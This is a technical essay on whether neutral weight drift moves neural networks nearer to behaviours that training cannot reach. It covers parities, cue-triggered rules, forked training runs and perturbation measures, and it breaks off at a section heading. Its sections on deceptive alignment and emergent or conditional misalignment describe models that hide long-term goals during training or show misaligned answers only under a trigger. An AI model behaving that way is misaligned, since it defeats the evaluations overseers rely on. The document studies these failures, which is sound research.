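A network with output ax + wc, where x is an ordinary input and c is a cue that is always 0 in training, gets no training signal for the weight w. The gradient for w is the output error times c, which is zero on every example. If w starts at 0 and the target behaviour appears only when w exceeds 1, gradient descent never reaches it. Injected noise does move w, and if w drifts with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of runs end beyond 1. But drift has to move w all the way past 1, because the gradient is zero at every value of w. A model at w = 0.9 is nearer to the target, yet further gradient descent on the same data leaves it at 0.9. Being nearer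 matters only if somebody later trains the model with the cue switched on.

Gradient descent can fail because the signal is too small. An example is the loss L(x) = −exp(−x²/2), which is nearly flat except for a pit at x = 0. At x = 10 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so gradient descent makes no progress. At x = 3 the slope is 0.03, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the pit in under 200 steps, so drift only has to bring the model to the pit's edge. This is the most favourable case for the hypothesis, but drift's chance of success depends on the codimension. If the pit has ten dimensions instead of one, a random walk that starts at distance 10 has only a (3/10)⁸ chance, or about 0.00007, of ever coming within 3.

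For a barrier, take

L(x, y) = (1 − y/5)² (x² − 1)²

The loss is zero along two valleys, x = −1 and x = 1. The ridge between them has a height of 1 at y = 0 and falls to zero at y = 5. Suppose the model is in the left valley and fine-tuning adds a constant slope of 0.1 towards the right one. At y = 0, the steepest part of the ridge has a slope of about 1.5, so the model stays in the left valley. If it has drifted along the valley to y = 4, the steepest part has a slope of only 0.06, and the model crosses to the right valley. If the ridge were equally high everywhere, drifting along the valley would not help.

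Even without drift, fine-tuning would eventually get round this ridge, because the added slope holds the model slightly up the side of the valley, where a weak force pushes it towards larger y. Getting round the ridge takes roughly 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so fine-tuning can reach the right valley in 100,000 steps but not in 10,000.

### Parities and hidden progress

Parity rules are the best-studied targets that are hard to learn by gradient descent. When inputs are +1 or −1, a parity is the product of a chosen set of them. A guess that identifies all but one of the chosen inputs predicts the parity no better than chance, as in Fidalgo and Ye's simulations.

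Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient reveals about which parity is the target. They pick one of the 2ᵈ parities on d inputs at random and ask how much the gradient at a given parameter setting varies with that choice. The variance is at most

G²/2ᵈ

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 inputs, the bound is about a billionth of G². In their experiments, a network large enough to represent every parity did no better than guessing at around 30 inputs. This is strong evidence rather than proof. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs, so showing that SGD fails takes a further argument.

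Parities that depend on only a few inputs are much easier to learn. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) also used up to 30 inputs, but the parity depended on only two, three or four of them. Given a suitable learning rate, 15 kinds of network learned it within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. The loss stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly.

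Barak and colleagues found evidence that a curve like that comes from gradual learning rather than a blind search that gets lucky. A blind search has the same chance of success at every step, so in a large number of runs some should succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Runs that began with the same weights but saw different random data also took similar times, so the starting point mattered more than the noise. The weights also changed steadily throughout. At the start, the average gradient is slightly larger for the inputs that matter than for the others, and training slowly amplifies the difference long before the accuracy improves.

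A flat loss curve is therefore not evidence of drift. A drift experiment can use the same three checks: looking for very early successes, rerunning a checkpoint with new data orders, and comparing the weight movement with that of a network trained on random labels.

Parities can also be ranked by difficulty. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) write a target as a sum of products of inputs. Its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The rule z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of 1, while z₁z₂z₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that with d inputs, SGD on fresh data needs on the order of d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps for a leap of 1, and prove a version for a special class of targets and networks. With 100 inputs, the product of six of them would take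 on the order of 10¹⁰ steps. Adding the product of the first three of those six to the target lowers the leap to 3 and the number of steps to about 10⁴.

This suggests that drift could help if it happened to produce a unit that computes z₁z₂z₃, because the network's remaining leap would then be shorter. But such a unit is itself a parity of three inputs, and drift would have to produce it without guidance.

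The scale is valid only when training uses each batch once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice gets past the leap limits for a much broader class of targets. A ranking of targets by leap may therefore be wrong for an experiment that trains for several passes over the same data.

There is direct evidence that random movement doesn't help networks learn large parities. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) add Gaussian noise to every step of gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer. They prove that the gradients are so small that the weights follow almost a pure random walk, and that the network learns nothing useful unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the parity. This happens even though a solution with modest weights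 exists. With typical settings, the guarantee applies only to parities of roughly a thousand inputs or more.

Random movement can even make a target harder to learn. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) study the parity of all d inputs in *Learning High-Degree Parities*. If every weight in the first layer starts at exactly +1 or −1, a wide enough network can learn this parity in a single step of gradient descent. If the weights start at Gaussian random values, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing in any feasible number of steps. Adding Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights is harmless if its standard deviation is of order 1/d. They expect learning to fail when the noise is above some constant size, but they prove only part of the argument. Since almost every setting of the weights has chance-level loss on this task, a network could drift from the good starting point to a bad one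 without a visible change in loss.

### Behaviours that reinforcement learning never samples

In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward only for what it does, so no reward, however large, can strengthen a behaviour it never produces.

Suppose the target is a particular sequence of ten tokens, and the model currently gives each token a probability of 1 in 8 after the ones before it. The whole sequence then has a probability of about one in a billion. A million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing it, so it is practically out of reach of training. If drift moderately raised each token's probability, to 1 in 3, the sequence would appear about 17 times in a million attempts, and training could reinforce it.

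The signal here is too small rather than absent, because the exact gradient of the expected reward is never quite zero. That makes such behaviours promising targets. They are also easy to measure, since the experimenter can compute the probability of the sequence directly, long before the model produces it. The main danger is that the model has merely become more random, which would raise the probability of nearly every unlikely sequence. The experimenter could detect this by comparing the target with a few hundred other sequences that were equally unlikely at baseline.

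### Rules that depend on a missing cue

The closest toy version of a hidden goal is a rule that takes effect only when the model sees a cue that never occurs in training. Let x₁ be an input that equals 1 in all the training data, and let f(x) be a rule that fits the data. Then

f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x)

fits equally well for any function Δ, because the second term is zero whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is −1, the model's behaviour depends on Δ, about which the training data say nothing.

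*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) proves for several simple kinds of network that training tends to produce the rule whose products involve as few inputs as possible, and reports the same tendency in some transformers. If the true rule is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, the network learns x₂ + x₃x₄ and ignores the cue, x₁. A rule that depends on the cue should therefore be absent at baseline without any extra work. But very large learning rates weaken this tendency, which is another reason not to vary the learning rate between arms. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) gives a non-Boolean example in which the tendency does not hold.

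Minibatch noise is poorly suited to reaching these targets because it has no component along directions that affect only the response to the cue. That response can still change as a side effect when other weights change, since most weights affect the responses to many inputs. For the response to the cue to drift freely, the experimenter has to inject noise.

The definition of the target should name a specific response. Nearly every kind of damage to the network would satisfy "behaves differently when the cue is present", but "follows rule B accurately when the cue is present" is much harder to satisfy by accident.

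Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze game. In most mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked as well as looking for the cheese. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in around 10% of the mazes. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and placing it away from the dish in about 1% of the mazes was enough to stop the mouse from heading for the dish.

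Let α be the share of mazes in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. By raising α from 0, an experimenter can vary the signal continuously from none to a usable one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than the permitted shortfall in return, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as near-optimal. So when α is 0.01, a tolerance τ of 0.01 on training loss can let a mouse switch goals without breaking the rule that performance must stay level.

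In this game, the mouse learns to go to the corner by default, so an untrained network can easily reach that behaviour. A drift experiment should therefore begin with a mouse that reliably looks for the cheese, continue training only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, and measure how easily the mouse switches to going to the corner. Because training may favour the simpler goal, it could itself pull the mouse towards the corner, and the experimenter would again need an arm with injected noise to separate that pull from drift.

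### Behaviour as a stand-in for a goal

All these targets are behaviours, whereas the hypothesis is about goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent's goal may have been to reach that place, but it might equally have learned to keep heading in one direction or to repeat a familiar route. More tests can rule out some of these descriptions, but no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative.

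*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if the training situations are ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the unintended goal in new situations. For example, a mouse that takes an efficient route to the corner in mazes it has never seen behaves as though the corner were its goal. If it bumps into walls when the cheese moves, it has lost its ability to navigate. An experimenter should count a run as a success only if the agent acts competently in situations that were not used in fine-tuning.

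### The dispute over deceptive goals

Safety researchers worry most about deceptive goals. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent would have any difficulty producing such a model.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that the path to a deceptive model is short. Early in training, a model learns a rough version of the intended goal. Training could correct it bit by bit, but each correction improves performance less than the one before, and only a very precise goal gives the best score. Training could instead make the rough goal more long-term. This small change greatly improves performance once the model also understands its situation, because the model will then do as well as it can on the training objective whatever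 its goal is. Hubinger adds that deceptive models are simpler to specify, because almost any long-term goal will do, but slower to run, because they have to work out each time that they should pursue the training objective.

Critics reply that the necessary properties are unlikely to arise together. A long-term goal doesn't improve training performance unless the model understands that it is in training, and that understanding doesn't lead to deception unless the model has a long-term goal. Gradient descent evaluates small changes to the current model, so it creates no pressure to develop either property. A slightly longer-term goal would even reduce performance by distracting the model from its present task. The critics also expect a pretrained language model to understand what its developers want well before it has long-term goals, in which case training can simply teach it to pursue the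 intended goal.

A toy loss helps to locate the disagreement. Let a stand for how long-term the goal is and b for how well the model understands its training, and let

L = −ab + c(a + b)

where c is the cost of having either property. If c is zero, the gradient at a = b = 0 is also zero, as the critics say. But the obstacle is fragile. If drift moves both to 0.01, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes them to 1 in about 50 steps. If c is 0.1, training pushes both properties back towards zero until their average exceeds 0.1, and the loss at that point is 0.01 higher than at the start. Neutral drift can then get across only if the tolerance is at least 0.01. If Hubinger is right, gradient descent needs no drift. If the critics are right, the importance of drift depends on the size of the cost, which nobody has measured.

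Joe Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" argument (2023) is that if a great many different long-term goals would each lead a model to perform well in training, one of them probably lies close to the model's existing goal, and training may settle on it because it requires the least change. Weights that produce such a goal would then lie near almost any starting point, much as sequences that fold into any typical RNA shape lie close to any random sequence, and drift would add little. The argument is weakest in its step from goals to weights, because two goals that seem similar to us may require very different weights. Gradient descent also follows the local slope, which does not necessarily lead to the nearest solution.

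Deceptive goals make a poor first target because there is little agreement about how far away they are. Both failure and success in reaching one would be hard to interpret, since a model that hides its goal behaves in training exactly like one that has no goal to hide. Experimenters can study the same question with rules that depend on a cue missing from training, on a scale where they can check the answer.

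### When an unwanted behaviour turns out to be close

Intuition about which behaviours are far away has failed in at least one case. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this in a survey registered before the results came out. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and measured an increase of 23.1 percentage points in deception.

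The narrow behaviour was harder to obtain, although it sounds like the smaller change. The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Training them required a penalty on changes in behaviour outside medicine. Without the penalty, fine-tuning led to general misalignment, which the related conference paper found to be more stable and more efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

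How close broad misalignment is depends on the model and the method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with adapters, small sets of extra weights whose rank limits how many independent directions of change they allow. In the 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the rank rose from 1 to 64, even though higher-rank adapters have more freedom to change the model. In the two smaller models, it was close to zero even at low rank. An experimenter who tried only high-rank adapters might have concluded that broad misalignment was out of reach.

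A model can also already have a behaviour that standard tests don't detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers under standard evaluation. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training, it gave a substantial number on two of the eight test questions. If the target behaviour depends on a cue, the experimenter has to test for it with that cue, and preferably with several similar ones, before declaring it absent at baseline.

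### A panel of targets

Any one target can mislead, so an experiment should use several. The experimenter should fix these targets, and the score that counts as success, before the runs begin. Choosing afterwards is risky even with honest intentions, because with five independent targets and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The main test should therefore use one target, and the others should help interpret its result.

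| Target | Obstacle for gradient descent | Expected effect of neutral drift |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels of two familiar classes | none | little; checks that fine-tuning works and the model can still learn |
| Follow a specified second rule when a missing cue appears | no signal | possible gain if the noise reaches the relevant weights |
| Produce a specified sequence that the model never samples | signal too small | possible gain, with a sharp threshold |
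| Compute the parity of two, three or four inputs out of 30 | small signal that shrinks with each added input | little |
| Compute the parity of a random half of 30 inputs | almost no signal | none |

The easy target guards against a false negative. If the drifted model can no longer learn to swap two labels, it has lost plasticity, and we can't draw conclusions about drift from its failure on the harder targets. The parity of 15 inputs guards against a false positive, as would an arbitrary table of answers if random search around the model finds no good solution for it. If the drifted models appear nearer to one of these, the cause is probably something other than neutral drift, such as a leak of test data or a flaw in the measure of nearness.

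The experimenter needs the graded targets in between because they cannot know beforehand which level of difficulty would reveal a difference between the two arms. A target that both arms always reach, or never reach, is uninformative. A short pilot on separate checkpoints can find a level at which the undrifted model rarely succeeds, and the experimenter can then fix that level for the main experiment. All the target behaviours must be absent at baseline, which means that the model scores no better than chance or, for sequences, gives the target a probability below a stated limit.

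### What failed attempts establish

To call a target unreachable, the experimenter has to try to reach it from the undrifted model and fail. Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of 60 runs succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 5% (p = 0.049 for n = 60). Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs with no success. Neither result shows that the rate is zero, and a developer who trains many models might care about a rate well below 1%.

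The 60 runs also have to be independent. Ten reruns from each of six checkpoints may not count as 60 attempts, because the checkpoint may determine the outcome, much as the starting weights largely determined how long the parity networks took. If the checkpoint completely determines the outcome, the experimenter has only six independent results, and the bound on the success rate across checkpoints rises from 5% to 39%.

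The bound applies only to the training budget used. If a parity network typically needs 20,000 steps and every run stops at 10,000, all 60 will probably fail, even though nearly all would have succeeded with twice as many steps. Extending a few failed runs to ten times the budget takes little compute and can reveal this problem.

The bound also applies only to the method tested. Reusing batches, changing the rank of an adapter, or starting from different weights can each bring a target within reach. The experimenter should try several reasonable methods, give each the same tuning effort, and report a separate bound for each. The experimenter can then conclude that the target is out of reach of those methods within that budget, which is all the third claim of the hypothesis requires.

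The number of successes among the drifted models also matters when comparing arms. If each arm has 60 runs and the control arm has no successes, the drift arm needs at least five to show a difference. With four, chance alone would put all of them in the drift arm about 6% of the time, and with five about 3%.

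## Baseline checkpoints and branching runs

So far the comparison has been with "the undrifted model", but a training run produces many models that could play this role. Suppose that a drifted model needs 600 fine-tuning examples to reach the target. In an invented experiment, five possible baselines might compare with it as follows:

| Baseline | Examples needed | Apparent saving from drift | Rival explanation left open |
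|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 20,000 | 19,400 | everything learned in training |
| Early checkpoint | 3,000 | 2,400 | learning since that checkpoint |
| First checkpoint at the final loss | 800 | 200 | late learning, leftover noise, a lucky measurement |
| Copy left untrained from that point | 700 | 100 | late learning, systematic pulls |
| Separately trained model with the same loss | 500 | −100 | differences between seeds |

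The drifted model is the same in every row, yet drift seems to reduce the number of examples needed by 19,400 in one comparison and increase it by 100 in another.

A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so comparing a trained model with it mostly measures the benefits of training. An early checkpoint has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Neither baseline matches the drifted model's training loss, so neither satisfies the definition of Δ. The random network is still worth measuring, because if the trained model needs more examples than the untrained one, it has probably lost plasticity.

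The first checkpoint to reach the final loss is a better choice, but measurement error tends to make the selected checkpoint too early. Suppose the true loss falls by 0.001 from one checkpoint to the next and each measurement has a random error of 0.01. The first checkpoint that seems to reach the final loss will typically come about 11 checkpoints too early, when the true loss is still about 0.01 too high. It may also come from a stage with a higher learning rate, when noise in the updates kept the model further up the sides of the loss valley.

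A copy left untrained from that point is the best main baseline, because it starts from the same weights as the drifted models and goes through the same cooldown. The experiment still needs the control arm to account for later learning.

Each separately trained model has its own initial weights and data order, so we can learn little from just one. With a group of them, we can check whether the baseline is so unusual, like the parent P450 enzyme, that drift would bring it nearer to the target just by making it more typical.

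### Forking a trained network

The branching design makes many copies of one network and lets them diverge:

1. Train until the loss is level. Save the weights, the optimiser's running averages, and the current position in the data and the learning-rate schedule.
2. Make the copies, or branches, and set at least one aside untrained.
3. Give each remaining branch its own data order or its own injected noise, and keep everything else the same.
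4. Train these branches for the same number of steps on the same data.
5. Put every branch through the same cooldown, including the untrained one.
6. Measure each branch's loss, outputs, weights and nearness to the target. Compare the branches with one another and with their parent.

Comparing the branches helps separate random movement from directed movement. The displacement of branch i from the parent is m + rᵢ, where m is common to all branches and rᵢ is random with mean zero. Learning and systematic pulls contribute to m, and neutral drift contributes to rᵢ. The random parts of different branches are independent, so the dot product of two branches' displacements averages ‖m‖². The squared length of one displacement averages ‖m‖² + E‖r‖². If every branch moves 10 units and the cosine of the angle between two branches' displacements averages 0.36, the common movement has a length of 6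 and the random movement a length of 8.

*Trajectory Soup* (2026) measures similar angles between branches of a language model. All the branches come from one checkpoint, so their weights correspond one to one. Separately trained networks may have the same neurons in a different order, which makes their weights harder to compare.

The branches' nearness to the goal can be split in the same way. A shift in their average nearness suggests learning or a pull, and the spread around that average suggests random movement. Some of the spread is measurement error, which the experimenter can estimate by fine-tuning the same branch several times.

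Branches of one parent also resemble one another more than separately trained models do. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, forked small language models at different points and showed each branch the remaining data in a different order. They measured diversity by how much the loss falls when one pools the models' predictions. Compared with fully independent runs, the branches lose a share of this diversity that is roughly

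0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the fork and T is the total. A fork halfway through loses about 63%, and by extrapolation a fork with a tenth of training left loses about 82%. Late branches also had less time to diverge, so the formula does not isolate the effect of shared history. Even so, many branches from a single parent explore a small part of what training can produce, and a drift experiment needs several parents.

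### From data order to a single weight

Researchers have used forked training runs for years to find out when the outcome of training becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on a straight line between the weights of the two finished networks. They called the network stable if the error along the line stayed less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends. They averaged each result over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders.

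When they forked at initialisation, every network except a small digit classifier was unstable, and in the middle of the line the error rose to the level of random guessing. Stability came early in training, as measured by test error:

| Network | Share of training before the fork |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% |

Copies forked later have fewer steps in which to separate, which alone could have produced this result. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the fork in two of the networks and trained every copy for a full-length run. The results were indistinguishable from before. In a drift experiment, branches from a very early fork can therefore end up in regions separated by high error. Any difference in how near they are to a goal could come from the region each one reached rather than from drift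 within it.

In these experiments, the data order kept pushing the copies apart after the fork. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed that noise by training both copies on identical batches. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it and changed one copy slightly before continuing. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a loss barrier between the finished networks. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After half of training, only changes as large as 10% of the initial weights had an effect.

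Longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of their tasks. Experimenters who measure nearness by fine-tuning should therefore expect it to amplify small differences between starting points.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues examined how such changes affect individual answers. They trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and forked it at ten checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they changed one copy by a relative amount of about 0.00001 and trained both copies on the same batches. Copies forked at step 2,000 disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps, though their losses were nearly equal. These copies gave different answers to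 28 of 200 questions about everyday physics, but both answered 56.0% correctly. In copies forked at step 4,000, the same change altered none of the answers.

The learning rate explains much of this contrast. Across the ten checkpoints, its correlation with how far apart the copies' updates ended up was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score. Forking at a low learning rate therefore makes accidental divergence less likely. Changing the Adam optimiser's running averages separated the copies about as much as changing the weights did, so the experimenter should either copy these averages into every branch or reset them in every branch.

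Changing the data order made held-out loss (loss on data kept out of training) differ between the copies by about 0.5, compared with at most 0.06 after a one-off change. The model was still learning, so these branches were not drifting neutrally, but the result shows that a new data order does not guarantee equal loss.

### Checking that the drift was neutral

After the fork and the cooldown, each drifted branch should have the same loss as its parent, on both training and held-out data. The whole confidence interval for the difference in loss should lie within the tolerance τ. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, since a small test can miss a real one.

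An equal average can also hide large changes. Suppose the parent has a loss of 0.50 on each of 1,000 held-out examples, and one of its branches compares with it like this:

| Examples | Parent's loss | Branch's loss | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 61% before and after |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | rises from 61% to 90% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | falls from 61% to 41% |
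| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

The average has not moved, but a fifth of the examples have changed by 0.40. If the 100 gains are all in chemistry and the target behaviour requires chemistry, the branch has moved nearer to the target by learning chemistry at the expense of something else. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.18, so the average change over 1,000 examples is uncertain by about ±0.011. Showing that the averages agree to within 0.005 would take about 5,000 examples.

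The experimenter should record how performance on each example changes in every branch, then compare the branches. The branches are learning if the same 100 examples improve in all 20, but the movement looks random if each branch improves on different examples.

It makes sense to require equal average loss, as the definition of neutral drift does, rather than equal loss on every example. As described earlier, minibatch noise acts along flat directions mainly where the loss rises on some examples and falls on others. The stricter rule would therefore exclude much of the drift that ordinary training produces and leave mostly drift from injected noise. It also makes sense to report separately how the result changes when the experimenter limits the loss changes on individual examples.

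Even equal loss on every example leaves something out, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% and two wrong answers 40% and 10%, and after drifting it gives the wrong answers 10% and 40%. The loss is unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does detect the swap:

D = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼ ≈ 0.42

where p and q are the probabilities before and after, and D is zero only if they are identical. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough scale. After 1,000 steps, branches with a symmetric version of this divergence near 0.0005 disagreed on 1% to 1.5% of the most likely tokens, and branches with a divergence near 0.20 disagreed on about 27%.

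The divergence should be small on inputs like those in training, but it may be larger on other inputs, where behaviour should change if the hypothesis is correct.

### Learning after the loss has flattened

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial datasets generated by simple rules. Some networks memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones until much later, when they reached a perfect score on those too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. If an experimenter forks a network after it memorises but before it generalises, its branches will get nearer to anything that depends on the rule, even without drift, while training loss stays constant.

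Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example with two weights. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, training reaches roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps. The training loss is then almost zero, but the model outputs about 10 for 3 + 5. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where their overall size is smallest. The model can now add any two numbers. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, its expected squared error, (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², has fallen from about 2 to almost 0.

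Weight decay drives every branch along the line towards the same point, so this movement is not neutral drift, even though the line is a neutral set. Musat proves more generally that, with a very small learning rate and very weak weight decay, a network that already fits its data follows the path along the zero-loss set that shrinks its weights fastest. In the branching design, this movement would appear in the common part, m.

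Waiting for late learning to finish can take a long time. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes a slow stage whose length is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. With the settings in the earlier weight-decay example, the timescale is about 10,000 steps, and the experimenter would have to wait several times that long before forking. Turning weight decay off does not reliably avoid the wait, because delayed generalisation can persist without it in the model that *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses.

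Grokking is best known from small arithmetic tasks, but Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also induced it in image, language and molecule tasks. They had to induce it, which suggests that dramatic cases are uncommon in such tasks. A milder form would still be a problem for an experiment meant to detect a small effect.

Held-out loss reveals late learning only if the held-out data test what the network is learning. A better safeguard is to start branches at several points along the plateau, much as Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from bacteria of different generations. Leftover learning runs out, so any gain it causes should be smaller in branches that start later. Unless weight decay or curvature has begun to confine the random walk, a gain from neutral drift should not shrink in this way, because a free random walk covers the same average squared distance in 10,000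 steps whenever it begins.

One can also test directly whether further learning would bring the model nearer to the target. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) describes a suitable design for networks that learn parities. Three branches started from identical weights with the same optimiser reset. One received new examples, another received the same number of duplicates, and the third received nothing extra. If new examples bring a network much nearer to the target than duplicates do, learning is a serious alternative to drift as an explanation for how networks get near that target.

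### What public checkpoints can offer

Forking many networks takes a lot of compute, but researchers have already published thousands of checkpoints from repeated training runs. The most useful collection for this purpose is probably *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. The paper also lists ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes, each with 600 intermediate checkpoints.

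An observational test would measure nearness to a target at successive late checkpoints to see whether it improves faster than the falling loss can explain. But loss and time change together. If the loss falls by 0.01 every 10,000 steps, a gain in nearness per 10,000 steps is also a gain per 0.01 of loss, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of time from the effect of loss. The PolyPythias models' answers were still changing at the end of training, and their agreement with the final answers was still rising.

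The learning rate also falls through most of each run, and the models' internal representations change less as it falls. The amounts of drift, learning and leftover noise therefore all vary with the learning rate schedule. For a related reason, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could not reliably measure how the diversity of public models changes with training. Public model collections lack clean checkpoints after a cooldown, so the team had to train its own small models.

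Comparing seeds at the same step does not solve this. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so the runs have no common parent. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions settles at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters also had loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy. If the models that moved furthest were nearest to a target, the cause could be drift, faster learning or unstable training.

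The collection is more useful as a source of parents. An experimenter could take a late checkpoint from each of the ten seeds, train it at a low, constant learning rate until the loss levels off, and then fork it. The smallest models take little enough compute to train dozens of branches per seed. Measuring nearness in the published checkpoints would also show how much it varies between seeds, and therefore how many parents the experiment needs.

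## Measuring nearness by random perturbation

Forking a network into dozens of branches is useful only if the experimenter can measure how near each branch is to the target. One way to do this without further training is to make many copies of a branch, add random noise to each copy's weights, and count how many copies show the target behaviour. If many do, the target is close in many directions.

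### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the share of successful copies the solution density. For a model with parameters θ and a score s, it is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every parameter, and m is the margin by which the score has to rise. If δ(0.05) is 0.1, one noisy copy in ten gains at least five percentage points.

To estimate the density:

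1. Fix σ, the margin and the test questions, and score the original model.
2. Draw a noise vector, add it to the weights, score the result and restore the original weights.
3. Repeat this N times and divide the number of successes by N.

With 500 copies and a true density of 0.1, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or about 0.013. The method uses no gradients, so the score can be anything the experimenter can measure, such as how often an agent cheats.

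Noise that is small for each weight can still move the whole model far. In a model with 4 billion parameters, noise with σ = 0.005 moves the weights a distance of about 316. The language model that Hoy and colleagues trained with evolution strategies drifted only 87 in its first 100 steps.

Gan and Isola used this value of σ to make 500 noisy copies each of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. These shares are values of δ(0), so they include copies that only tied with the original, but the density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a real improvement.

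The zero for the smallest model depends on the noise level. In another experiment, Gan and Isola made 5,000 copies of the same model, adding noise with σ between 0.001 and 0.003. They picked the 50 copies that did best on 200 training questions and took a majority vote of their answers. The vote answered 54.1% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, compared with 39.9% for the original model and 41.0% for a vote among repeated answers from the original. Better weights therefore existed closer to the original ones, and the stronger noise had probably damaged every copy. Part of the trend with model size may reflect how much noise a model can tolerate.

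Most of the successful copies were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks and subtracted the average correlation between tasks from 1. The result is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size. But noisy scores also weaken correlations, which could make copies look more specialised than they are.

If most random changes to a model leave it at least as good at a task, drift will usually leave it at least as good too, whichever path it takes. Gan and Isola suggest this may partly explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards sometimes works.

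### Three neighbourhoods made by learning

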